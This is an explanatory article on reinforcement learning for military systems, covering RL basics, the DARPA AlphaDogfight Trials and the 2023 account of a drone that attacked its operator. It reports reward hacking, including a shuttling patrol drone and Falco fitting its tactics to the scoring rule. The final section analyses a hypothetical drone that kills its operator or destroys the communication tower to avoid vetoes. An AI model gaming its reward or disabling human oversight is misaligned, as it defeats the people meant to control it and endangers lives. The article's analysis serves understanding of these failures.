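# Reinforcement learning for autonomous military systems: trial-and-error training and its safety limits

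## How reinforcement learning works and where it can fail

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule turns the results into a number, and a training algorithm changes the program to make actions that led to high scores more likely. Nobody has to supply the correct action. RL became widely known for producing programs that beat strong human players at Go, Atari video games and the strategy game StarCraft II. Armed forces and their contractors have since used it to make software that flies fighter aircraft, commands units in wargames and controls small drones.

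In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program being trained, and the environment is everything it interacts with. For a program that flies a combat aircraft, the environment includes the air, the aircraft's own engine and wings, and the enemy.

### A patrol drone on a grid

One example is a drone that patrols a field of 25 cells, five by five. It starts from a base in one corner. Four of the cells contain checkpoints, which the drone inspects by flying into them, and one cell contains a radio mast. Its battery gauge has ten levels.

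The state describes the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the drone's cell, its battery level and which checkpoints it has already inspected, which makes at most 25 × 10 × 16 = 4,000 states. In each state the agent has four possible actions, a move north, south, east or west. Transitions from one state to the next are partly random. A move east normally takes the drone one cell east, but one time in ten a gust pushes it somewhere else. The reward is the score for each step. The drone gets 1 when it first enters a checkpoint, −10 if it hits the mast or runs out of battery away from base, and 0 otherwise. A flight, called an "episode", ends with a landing at base, a crash or an empty battery.

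This kind of problem is called a Markov decision process. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control engineering, defines it as a tuple of five things, (S, A, p, r, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) gives the reward. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the drone got there. The state therefore has to include the record of inspected checkpoints. Without that record, two moments could look identical but call for different moves.

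A policy, written π, is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

maximise over π: E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The E stands for the average over everything chance might do, gusts included.

The discount factor, γ, determines how far into the future consequences affect the agent's choices. With γ = 0.9, a checkpoint that the drone reaches on its first move is worth 1 point and one that it reaches on its fifth is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so shorter routes score better. Murphy (2024), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that for an agent that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. If γ is too low, the agent becomes reckless. In the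 grid, an empty battery forty moves away carries a 10-point penalty, but at γ = 0.9 the discounted penalty is only about 0.15, far less than the 1 point for a nearby checkpoint.

The example also assumes that the drone's sensors reveal the whole state. If an intruder were moving about the field and the drone could detect it only in neighbouring cells, the agent would face partial observability, meaning it would have to act without seeing everything that matters. Long-range air combat poses the same problem. The usual remedies are to feed the policy its last several observations or to use a neural network with a memory. Both are approximations, because most such problems are too computationally demanding to solve exactly. Murphy adds that policies with memory are often effective but typically do not plan actions to gather information, and this is a serious gap for a military agent.

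### Learning values from experience

One family of methods estimates values to find a good policy when the agent isn't given the transition probabilities. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. The value of a state and an action together, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and it is more useful for choosing a move. With a table of correct Q-values, the agent just takes the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

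Q-learning fills in the table from experience. After each move it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, and "max" selects the highest entry for the state the drone has reached.

Suppose the drone is one cell west of a checkpoint and has never moved east from there, so the entry for that move is still 0. It moves east, enters the checkpoint and earns a reward of 1. The best entry in the new state is 2, because three more checkpoints remain and earlier flights have found some of them. With γ = 0.9, the estimated value of the move from this one experience is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The old estimate was 0, so the error is 2.8. With η = 0.5, the algorithm corrects half of the error, and the new entry is 1.4. If the same thing keeps happening, the entry rises to 2.1, then to 2.45, and continues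 towards 2.8. The algorithm corrects only part of the error each time because a single flight may have been lucky with the wind.

The update uses one estimate to improve another, so knowledge of a reward spreads backwards from where the agent found it. Murphy shows this with a corridor of three cells, a reward of 1 at the far end, a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. After the first episode, only the forward move from the last cell has a value, which is 1. After the second, the forward move from the middle cell has a value of 0.9, and after the third, the one from the first cell has a value of 0.81. Learning these values takes three episodes even in a three-cell corridor, and real tasks have thousands of steps between a decision and its result. The table still provably converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate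 shrinks at a suitable pace.

### From tables to neural networks

The patrol grid needs a table of 16,000 entries, which a computer can handle easily. But an aircraft's position, speed and attitude vary continuously, as do its stick and throttle settings, so no table could list them all. Developers therefore replace the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the state and outputs estimated values, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the same error that Q-learning reduces in its table. Similar states get similar values, including states that never came up in training. This is the main advantage of using a network, but it also means the proof no longer applies. Murphy describes a known counterexample with seven states and no rewards, so every true value is zero, yet the weights of even a simple approximation to the table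 grow without limit.

Picking the highest-value action is also difficult when the drone must choose from a continuous range of throttle settings instead of four moves. Policy-gradient methods avoid this by adjusting the policy directly. The network takes the state as input and outputs a probability distribution over actions. After a batch of flights, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. It needs only recorded experience, with no knowledge of the drone's physics. But the signal is noisy, since a sensible move in an unlucky flight looks like a bad one. Actor-critic methods reduce this noise by pairing the policy, called the actor, with a critic, usually a second network, that estimates the expected outcome.

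Two algorithms of this type appear often in military work. The first is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO aims to keep each change to the policy small. It compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and gives no credit for pushing that ratio beyond a set band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If the old policy moved the drone east half the time in some state, and moving east went well, the update gains nothing by raising the probability above 0.6. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that an untrained random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO with this band averaged 0.82. The same method without any limit averaged −0.39, because on one task training left the robot performing far worse than the random policy.

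*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm developed at Berkeley in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. When two routes to a checkpoint are equally good, the best policy under this rule uses both, so training tries a wider range of behaviour. The algorithm also stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, whereas PPO makes a few passes over each batch of flights, then discards it and collects a new one.

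PPO normally has a critic too, despite its name, and Schulman and colleagues label their own procedure "actor-critic style". In practice, soft actor-critic differs from PPO by reusing old data and rewarding randomness, although PPO can optionally include a similar bonus for randomness. Reusing data matters most when the simulator is slow. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) chose soft actor-critic for a dogfighting agent built at Lockheed Martin, and they credit it with matching PPO's stability while making better use of data.

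### Exploration, simulators and self-play

A drone that always makes the move with the highest current value will never discover that an untried route is better. It has to explore by sometimes taking actions that look worse. The simplest method is to pick a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise take the one that looks best. At ε = 0.1, a flight of forty moves contains about four random ones, and some of those will happen right beside the mast. This makes performance erratic during training. Schoellig and colleagues show this with an agent that learns to balance a pole on a cart. Its scores swing widely and can get worse for a while, partly because of the random actions.

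Developers train in simulators mainly for safety. They can restart a simulator after a crash, but they could not let a live missile launcher try random actions to find out which ones score well. The other reason is the amount of experience that training requires. According to Haarnoja and colleagues, even relatively simple tasks need millions of steps, and a real drone making one decision a second would have to fly nonstop for more than eleven days to collect one million. A simulator can run much faster than real time and in many copies at once. A variant called offline RL learns from a fixed record of earlier operations instead of exploring, but its policies may encounter situations that the record barely covers.

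Random exploration works badly when rewards are rare. If the patrol drone scored only after inspecting all four checkpoints, an untrained agent might fly thousands of times without earning a point. Engineers often respond with reward shaping, which adds extra rewards along the way, but these need careful design. Suppose the drone gets a bonus of 0.5 for every move that brings it closer to the nearest uninspected checkpoint, and it is right next to the last one. Flying in earns 1.5 and ends the bonuses. Stepping away and back again earns 0.5 on every second move, for a discounted return of almost 2.4 if the battery lasts. Training would therefore favour moving back and forth, and the checkpoint would stay uninspected.

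In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, an account of a simulated dogfighting contest by the Johns Hopkins University laboratory that ran it, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) warn that shaped rewards are prone to encourage unintended behaviour of this kind. Engineers can partly address this by assigning each state a "potential" Φ and setting the bonus to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so that an agent loses about as much reward by leaving a high-potential state as it gains by returning. Murphy cites a 1999 proof that bonuses of this form change the total return only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same. They do not correct a flawed main reward.

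A combat simulator also has to provide an enemy. Developers can script one by hand, but an agent that trains only against a fixed script learns to beat that script. The common alternative is self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself. The opponent then improves as the agent does, without a human expert.

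*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the basic procedure of self-play, in which one side's policy stays frozen while the other adapts to it, and then the roles swap. A well-known weakness is that agents trained this way tend to specialise against the current opponent and lose the ability to beat earlier ones. The standard remedy is to keep a pool of old versions of the agents and draw opponents from it, favouring the harder ones. DeMay and colleagues used such a pool and regarded variety among opponents of similar skill as necessary to prevent overfitting, or fitting the training cases too closely. But the pool contains only opponents that training has produced, and a human enemy may fight in a way that none of them does.

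After training, developers normally freeze the weights. The agent still reacts to what it observes, but its policy no longer changes. Schoellig and colleagues treat this separation of learning from operation as typical, though they note that some researchers adapt policies while the machine is running. The case for freezing is strong for weapons, because a policy that kept changing after its tests would no longer be the one the testers had examined. However, a frozen agent cannot learn from its defeats, so an enemy trick that works will keep working until the developers retrain the agent.

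### What is learned and what is not

Most target recognition uses a different method, supervised learning, in which developers collect examples labelled with the right answers, such as thousands of images marked "truck" or "tank", and train a network to reproduce the labels. An RL agent learns from a score instead of right answers. The score often comes long after the decision that earned it, and the agent's own actions determine which situations it sees next. The two methods therefore fail differently. A recogniser may call a bus a tank, whereas an RL agent may recognise everything correctly and still have learned to do the wrong thing about it. Imitation learning lies between the two, since it applies supervised learning to recordings of an expert, using the expert's action in each situation as the label.

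Much military autonomy involves no learning. In *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) describe how developers traditionally build simulated opponents for pilot training. They interview experts, turn the answers into a conceptual model and then write it out as rules, for example as a finite state machine, a program that switches between a few set behaviours when certain conditions hold. One such rule might be to cut speed sharply when an opponent closes in from behind, so that he overshoots. The work is slow, and knowledge gets lost between the interview and the code. The simulated opponents also act so predictably that instructors have to control many aspects of them by hand. Gorton and colleagues, who work at Norway's defence research establishment, see learned behaviour as a possible solution. However, an engineer can read hand-written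 rules, which is a large advantage over a neural network, whose "rules" are spread over its weights and can't be checked line by line.

Many systems sold as "AI" contain little or no RL, so the label is a poor guide to how they work. A drone may combine a recogniser trained on labelled images with a hand-coded search pattern and attack sequence. Pope and colleagues wrote that autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems in service were still limited to deterministic, rule-based methods, and attributed this to a lack of trust in AI.

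Even when a system uses RL, the learned policy may control only part of it. The policy might choose an aircraft's heading and speed while conventional software works out how to move the control surfaces and other hand-written code decides when the policy may act. "An AI flew the aircraft" can describe any of these arrangements, so it helps to know which decisions the policy makes and what checks or changes its commands before they reach the hardware.

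### Three problems

None of the training methods above guarantees safety by itself. Schoellig and colleagues make this point about model-free RL, which learns without building a model of the environment and includes Q-learning, PPO and soft actor-critic. Engineers can add external protection, such as a separate monitor that overrides dangerous commands. This protection has to deal with three kinds of problems.

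Specification is the problem of writing a reward that expresses what the designers meant. Training maximises only the reward as written, so an agent can exploit any gap between that reward and the designers' intention. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores highly through behaviour that its designers did not want, as the shuttling drone does.

Transfer is the problem of carrying behaviour from the simulator into the real world. A policy fits the simulator it was trained in, including the simulator's mistakes. If gusts come one time in ten in training but one time in three over the real field, a route close to the mast that was safe enough in the simulator is not safe enough in the field. Engineers call the difference between simulator and world the sim-to-real gap. They have ways of narrowing it, but they can only allow for differences they have thought of.

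An agent is reliable against an adversary if it holds up when someone is trying to defeat it, which is hard to show through testing. Test results measure performance against the opponents in the test. For hazards such as weather or worn parts, a large enough sample tells engineers roughly what to expect. But an enemy looks for the rare situation in which the agent fails and creates it deliberately, so an agent that wins 99 tests in 100 may lose every real engagement with an enemy who has found the situation that defeats it.

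## The AlphaDogfight Trials: learning to win simulated dogfights

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, computer programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other at close range, using only guns. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, ran the contest from September 2019 to August 2020 as a prelude to Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme that aimed to put such software into real aircraft. Eight teams took part: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSys Science, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They ranged from major defence contractors to a firm of four people, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Heron, which had about 30 employees, won the contest. Its program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in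 all five of their simulated fights.

The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University built the simulator and organised the events. The simulator's physics came from JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates an aircraft's motion from the forces acting on it. An agent could set the F-16's ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, note that most earlier RL work on air combat had used cruder simulators or let the agent pick from ready-made manoeuvres. Direct control was hard to learn. The agents struggled simply to fly at the first trial, in November 2019, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an account of the finals. By the second trial, two months later, pilots thought the flying looked a lot like basic fighter manoeuvres.

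The task was much easier than a real dogfight in one respect, because the simulator always gave each agent the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. A human pilot has to keep the opponent in sight and judge its speed and direction by eye, often while looking back over a shoulder.

### What the score counted

The simulated guns fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone extending from its nose, at a distance d of between 500 and 3,000 feet. The cone was 2 degrees wide, so the agent had to point its nose to within 1 degree of the target. Inside the cone, damage built up at this rate:

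damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

This gives 0.8 damage per second of accurate pointing at 1,000 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, a simulated ground level that pilots call the "hard deck". If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

Once the target was in the cone, the formula depended only on distance, so a hit from head-on counted as much as a hit from behind. Shells had no flight time, so agents didn't need to aim ahead of a moving target, and ammunition was unlimited. The damage rate dropped to zero at distances under 500 feet, but there was no penalty for flying that close, even if an agent passed within a wingspan of the other aircraft. A win with almost no health left counted the same as a win without damage.

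The formula favoured pilots who held their aim at close range in a head-on pass. Suppose two aircraft fly at each other at a steady speed, each keeping the other in its cone. The damage rate climbs from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet, so three-quarters of the available damage comes in the second half of that approach. If both aim perfectly, they take equal damage. If one pilot's aim wavers, or he turns away early to avoid a collision, he gives up the most valuable part of the pass while his opponent is still scoring.

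### Training against frozen opponents

APL also supplied practice opponents. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. Others followed hand-written rules, and the most advanced, "AlphaMav0", learned by self-play in a training system called the Coliseum.

DeMay and colleagues drew opponents from a pool of frozen old versions held in the Coliseum. When a new version's win rate reached a set target, it joined the pool and training began on the next one. The Coliseum measured opponents' strength with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. On the usual chess scale, a player rated 200 points above another is expected to take about three-quarters of the game points between them.

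Elo gives each agent a single number, so it can't represent a situation in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This matters for dogfighting because an agent may have a high rating even though one style of opponent regularly defeats it.

The Coliseum combined self-play with a curriculum, a series of tasks that starts with an easy version of the problem. A first task might put the agent just behind a slow aircraft, where even clumsy flying sometimes points the nose at it. Each time the agent reached the target win rate, the Coliseum moved the task one step closer to a full dogfight. Starting with easy tasks lets the agent earn rewards early in training, when they would otherwise be scarce. DeMay and colleagues argue that a well-designed curriculum can make shaped rewards unnecessary, so that the agent learns from the real score alone.

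### Lockheed Martin's agent

Lockheed Martin's team also used a curriculum but relied heavily on shaped rewards. Its agent had two levels. The lower level had three policies, each a neural network that could fly a whole fight by itself. The upper level was a fourth network, the policy selector, which chose ten times a second which of the three should fly.

The first of the three, the "control zone" policy, is named after the region behind an enemy aircraft where a pursuer can counter any defensive move. Fighter pilots helped design its reward, a sum of six terms.

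| Term | What the agent gained or lost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Up to +1 for pointing at the opponent from behind, −1 for being in front of it | Get behind the enemy and stay there |
| Closure | A bonus for catching up from behind, which faded at short range | Approach without overshooting |
| Own gun | A bonus for holding the opponent in the sights at gun range | Do damage |
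| Enemy gun | A penalty for being in the opponent's sights | Avoid damage |
| Floor | Up to −4 for flying near the hard deck | Avoid crashing |
| Too close | Up to −2 for crowding the opponent from behind | Avoid overshooting |

Most of these terms rewarded the agent at each moment for being in a good position, so changing them could change the tactics it learned. Potential-based bonuses, by contrast, provably leave the best policy unchanged.

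The other two policies show how large that effect was. For the "aggressive shooter" and "conservative shooter", the team replaced the position, closure and too-close terms with a penalty that depended only on the track angle, the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent. When two aircraft fly nose to nose, the position term gives the control zone policy −1, the worst possible value, because it is in front of its opponent. The track-angle penalty gives the shooters 0, the best possible value, because their noses are on the target. As a result, the control zone policy learned to try to get behind the enemy, while the two shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

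The shape of the penalty also mattered. The team expressed the track angle as a fraction of 180 degrees and raised it to the power 4/9, which put much more weight on the last few degrees of aim than a proportional penalty would have. Improving its aim from 18 degrees to 1.8 degrees cut an agent's penalty by 0.23, compared with 0.09 under a proportional penalty.

The two shooters weighted hits differently by distance. The aggressive shooter's weight on a hit doubled as the range fell from 2,900 to 1,000 feet, roughly following the real damage formula. This shooter took the most damaging shots even when they left it open to a counter-attack. The conservative shooter, which weighted hits the same at every range, tended to hold a scoring position even if each second earned little.

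After training these policies, the team froze their weights and trained the selector. The selector's reward was closer to the real score because it consisted mostly of the two gun terms, plus a smaller track-angle penalty and the floor penalty. Each low-level policy had already learned to avoid the floor, but Pope and colleagues included the penalty again so that the selector would not learn to switch between policies in ways that took the aircraft too low.

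Training was slow because the flight model needed so much computation. A cloud machine with 64 processors and eight graphics chips could run only 21 copies of the simulator. A low-level policy took up to a month to reach its best performance, and a selector took up to a week. The agent fought 30 opponents in addition to copies of itself. It started with easy scripted opponents, and once it was winning more than half its fights, it faced harder opponents, some of which imitated rival teams' agents. It then fought the opponents that were harder to beat more often, with each appearing in at most 11.7% of fights.

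None of the three low-level policies was best in all situations. The aggressive shooter did better from head-to-head starts that favoured it, and the control zone policy did better from neutral starts, where positioning mattered more. Results also depended on the enemy's style. The conservative shooter won an average of 28 fights in 100 against the most aggressive versions of the full agent and 22 against the most defensive ones, while the aggressive shooter won 19 and 22. The selector used these differences to win at least as often as the best single policy against every opponent, and much more often against many of them.

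Before the finals, the team tested 13 versions of the full agent in 100 fights against each of three opponents that resembled earlier rivals. The version it entered won 191 of its 300 fights and lost 57, a margin of 134, compared with 52 for the first version. Another version, whose selector learned from the gun terms alone, had a margin of 91. Two later versions with the same low-level policies, but with the track-angle and floor terms restored, reached 119 and 126. This suggests that shaping helped even at the top level, where the reward was supposed to stay close to the real score, although the mix of starting positions in training had also changed slightly and may explain some of the difference.

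### How Heron won

The finals took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. After two days of preliminary fights, the top four teams met in a knockout, with 20 fights in each match. Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13 to 2, Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2, and Heron won the final against Lockheed 16 to 4.

Heron called its agent Falco. In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president Brett Darcey described a simpler reward than Lockheed's, based mainly on the track angle and the distance to the target. Heron began with soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Lockheed used, but switched to PPO in early 2020 after its agents stopped improving. The contest result doesn't show which algorithm is better, because the two teams also used different rewards, opponents and methods of control. Heron trained Falco in a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling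 the aircraft. Darcey said the training totaled 31 years of simulated flight.

Falco's main tactic was to turn towards the enemy at once and attack head-on. Nobody at Heron had programmed it to do this. Darcey's explanation was that the agents in the league had all become good at conventional manoeuvring, so it was hard to get a steady shot and many fights ended in draws. Agents that scored in the opening pass won more often, and Heron picked its entry from the winners.

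Precise aim made the tactic work. Most rivals seemed to adjust their controls 50 times a second, and Falco about ten. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, said in an online Q&A reported by Aviation Today that the slower rate made control smoother and forced the agent to line up a path that would keep the enemy inside the cone for the next few seconds. Aviation Week quotes him as saying that both sides did damage in nose-to-nose passes against Lockheed, but Lockheed's aim kept slipping out of the cone for fractions of a second while Falco's stayed in.

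Pope and colleagues, who built the Lockheed agent that lost these fights to Falco, report that it scored 7% more shots than Falco but from farther away, so each did less damage. At about 800 feet, their agent tended to stop attacking and manoeuvre for a better position in the next pass, while Falco kept attacking. Falco won most fights before that next pass, though often with little health left. When the Lockheed agent survived the first exchange, it could generally gain the upper hand.

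They suspect that their own training methods caused this. To give the shooters more practice at firing, they had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten. This made fights last through many passes, so it made sense to accept some damage now for a better position later, but with normal health doing so was often fatal. They had also left the opponent's health out of the agent's inputs, so the agent could not tell when it was one hit from winning.

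Their published reward formulas suggest another possible cause. The bonus for hitting the enemy fell to half its full value at 1,000 feet and to about 2% at 800 feet, but the penalty for being hit stayed close to its full value down to 500 feet. Inside 800 feet, then, the agent had almost nothing to gain by shooting and a lot to lose by being shot at. Yet the contest's own formula gave its highest damage rates at those distances. In the steady head-on pass described earlier, almost a quarter of the available damage lies between 800 and 500 feet. If this explanation is right, the agent broke off because its shaped reward favored doing so, even though the real score did not.

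After the final, Falco fought a human pilot, whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, "Banger". He had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course and had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. He flew from a chair with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset, which showed him an arrow pointing to the enemy aircraft when it was out of view. Falco won the first four fights with quick shots in the opening passes. Before the last fight, according to Verdict, Banger said that "the kind of standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working".

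In the fifth fight, Banger avoided the early shots by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the turn, then took the fight down to the hard deck. This was a clever choice because Heron's agents had hit the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. But Heron had since worked on fixing that fault, and Falco won again. Over the five fights, Falco made 15 valid gun attacks and Banger made none, according to The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*.

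### Air combat or the scoring rule?

These results could mean that Falco had learned the scoring rule rather than air combat. The best evidence is its head-on attacks. *Round One* (Center for Public Integrity, 2020) reports that Falco sometimes turned away within about 100 feet of a collision. American training rules keep pilots at least 500 feet apart and forbid head-on gun attacks. The distance is partly for safety, but it also reflects a danger in combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose his own engine. Falco's score did not account for debris, and the simulator did not include the safety "bubble" that surrounds each aircraft in training.

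The simplified gun also made the shot easier than it really is. A Navy squadron commander, writing in The War Zone, estimated that a pilot in a head-on pass has about three seconds when the gun could be effective. In that time the pilot has to work out range, lead and plane of motion while avoiding a collision. The commander considered it a low-probability shot even for someone allowed to practise it. Falco needed no lead because its "shells" arrived instantly, and it had the target's exact position. According to Verdict, Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said after the final that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact" that the organisers had not considered.

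He replied to the complaint about safety rules by saying that the simulator let both sides ignore them. Aviation Week quotes him saying both aircraft "were violating routinely" the limits on distance and shooting angle. Banger was as free as Falco to attack head-on, and in a war neither would have to observe training rules. Banger agreed that those rules had given him habits the agent could exploit, and said that in combat he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such shots.

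This is a good answer to the charge that the match was unfair, but a weaker one to the charge that it was unrealistic, because the training rules don't apply in war but aircraft can still collide. DARPA's plan at the time was for an agent to do the dogfighting while a pilot aboard the same aircraft managed the wider battle. Passing 100 feet from an enemy would risk that pilot's life, though the same maneuver might be worth the risk in a cheap aircraft with nobody aboard. The scoring rule treated the two cases the same, so training could not have taught Falco to distinguish them.

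There is also evidence that Falco had learned more than one tactic. Darcey said that when Lockheed's agent or Banger refused the head-on pass, Falco could out-turn them and get behind them in the conventional way. The Navy commander was impressed by how efficiently it managed its speed and height, which matter in any dogfight. Lockheed's agent also won its own match against a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5 to 0, partly by exploiting mistakes that let it into the control zone. Some of the simulator's simplifications helped Banger. In the last fight, both aircraft turned at 9 g for a long time, which would have exhausted him in a real cockpit. He could also change his tactics between fights, while Falco's policy was fixed.

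Falco seems to have learned to fly a simulated F-16 extremely well and to have fitted its tactics to the scoring rule. The finals could not show how much of its success depended on each, because every fight used the same rule. Researchers could test this by penalizing near-collisions or making head-on hits less damaging, then measuring how often the existing agent still won. There is reason to expect that it would perform somewhat worse. Scharre (2023) points out in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* that agents trained on games often adapt badly to small rule changes, although he also argues that armed forces will welcome superhuman precision because war does not have to be fair. Darcey himself expected problems if Falco flew in a team, since its tactics might depend on a human wingman making the same head-on passes.

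Experts disagreed about the contest's importance. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, called it "totally AI theater" in FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*. She suspected that DARPA had chosen dogfighting because it looked exciting and was relatively easy to program. Ian McCulloh of the consulting firm Accenture Federal Services thought this was an oversimplification and expected the result to encourage useful research. Darcey admitted that perfect information had given Falco a great advantage, but said the aim had been to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously. The trials supported that limited claim, but they provided much less evidence about how the agent would cope with a determined enemy, since five fights against one pilot is a small sample. Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores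 Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021) reports that a video-game pilot shot Falco down in a simulated fight in early 2021, which shows that the agent was beatable, though one kill doesn't establish a repeatable weakness.

Javorsek's worry about artefacts also influenced the work that followed. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* describes a February 2021 exercise in which two simulated F-16s fought one enemy together. DARPA added a longer-range missile and restrictions on firing when a friendly aircraft might be in the way. Javorsek said at the time that earlier efforts had proved brittle when moved to real aircraft because some solutions relied too much on features of the simulator.

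### The same agent on a different processor

Lockheed's team also found that identical fights sometimes ended differently when it moved its agent from the training computers to machines with a different type of graphics processor. The network, software and inputs were the same, but the outputs differed by about one part in a million, which was sometimes enough to turn a win into a loss or a loss into a win.

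Pope and colleagues suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, but had not confirmed it. A computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the total. Each of Lockheed's low-level networks had 12,288 neurons in its hidden layer, so it added thousands of numbers to produce a single command.

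An error of that size would not matter if it occurred once, but the agent issued commands 50 times a second, and each command changed the situation it responded to next. A tiny difference in the elevator setting slightly changed the aircraft's position, which slightly changed the next command. If such a gap doubled every second, it would grow a millionfold in 20 seconds. The scoring rule then magnified the effect, because an enemy took damage just inside the edge of the cone but none just outside it.

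To remove the unreliable digits, the team retrained all the policies with inputs cut to six decimal places and commands cut to two. If one processor calculated an elevator command of 0.431287 and another calculated 0.431288, both sent 0.43 to the aircraft. The coarser commands did no obvious harm, since the version that Lockheed entered in the finals used them and had the best test results of all 13.

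Truncation makes mismatches rare but cannot rule them out. If one processor produces 0.429999 and the other 0.430000, truncation turns these into 0.42 and 0.43, making the difference ten thousand times larger. With errors of 0.000001 and steps of 0.01, this should happen to roughly one command value in 10,000, assuming the values are evenly spread. The agent sent four values 50 times a second, so a mismatch would occur about once every 50 seconds on average. Many fights would end sooner, but a full 300-second fight would probably include several mismatches.

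A few reversed results might not change an agent's overall win rate, because reversals in opposite directions may cancel out. The finding matters more to anyone who tests an agent in a particular situation and expects the same behaviour in service. Engineers who replay a crash on an office computer with a different type of processor from the one aboard may see the aircraft fly safely past the point where it went down.

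## The drone said to have attacked its operator: when the reward is wrong

The best-known story of a military AI exploiting its reward describes a simulation that apparently never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it in May 2023 at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the society's account by Robinson and Bridgewater, describes a drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, and it killed the operator because refusals kept it from earning them. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton presented the simulation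 as his own side's work, saying, "We were training it in simulation".

The story spread quickly, and on 2 June the society added a correction, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the drone story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and didn't need to, since the outcome was plausible anyway. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also denied that the service had run any such simulation. The War Zone pointed out in June 2023 that headquarters might not know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin Air Force Base, where Hamilton worked. That is a fair reason to doubt Stefanek's denial, but no record of such a test has surfaced, and Hamilton, who would have known about one, withdrew the claim himself.

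Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the news site DefenseScoop (2023) that he did not think the attack could have happened as Hamilton described it. In the same article, Scharre said that RL agents often do surprising things, but rarely because they have some higher understanding and turn on their controller. More often they are "taking the directions literally or finding hacks in their reward system". An RL agent could learn to attack its operator without understanding what an operator is, but it would need a reward that favours the attack, a simulator in which the attack is possible, and enough random exploration to try it.

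### Counting the points

Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator vetoes half of the strikes. A drone that obeys earns 50 points, while one that first silences the operator and can then attack all ten sites earns 100. The reward counts only destroyed sites, so training would favour silencing the operator.

If the developers deduct P points for killing the operator, the attack earns 100 − P. This is less than 50 if P is above 50, so a penalty of 60 is enough to deter it. But destroying the radio tower also stops the vetoes, and it still earns 100 because it carries no penalty. If the developers penalise that too, the agent might learn to fly behind a hill where the radio signal can't reach it. Each penalty deters only one way of avoiding the vetoes, and the agent can still earn the extra 50 points through any that isn't penalised.

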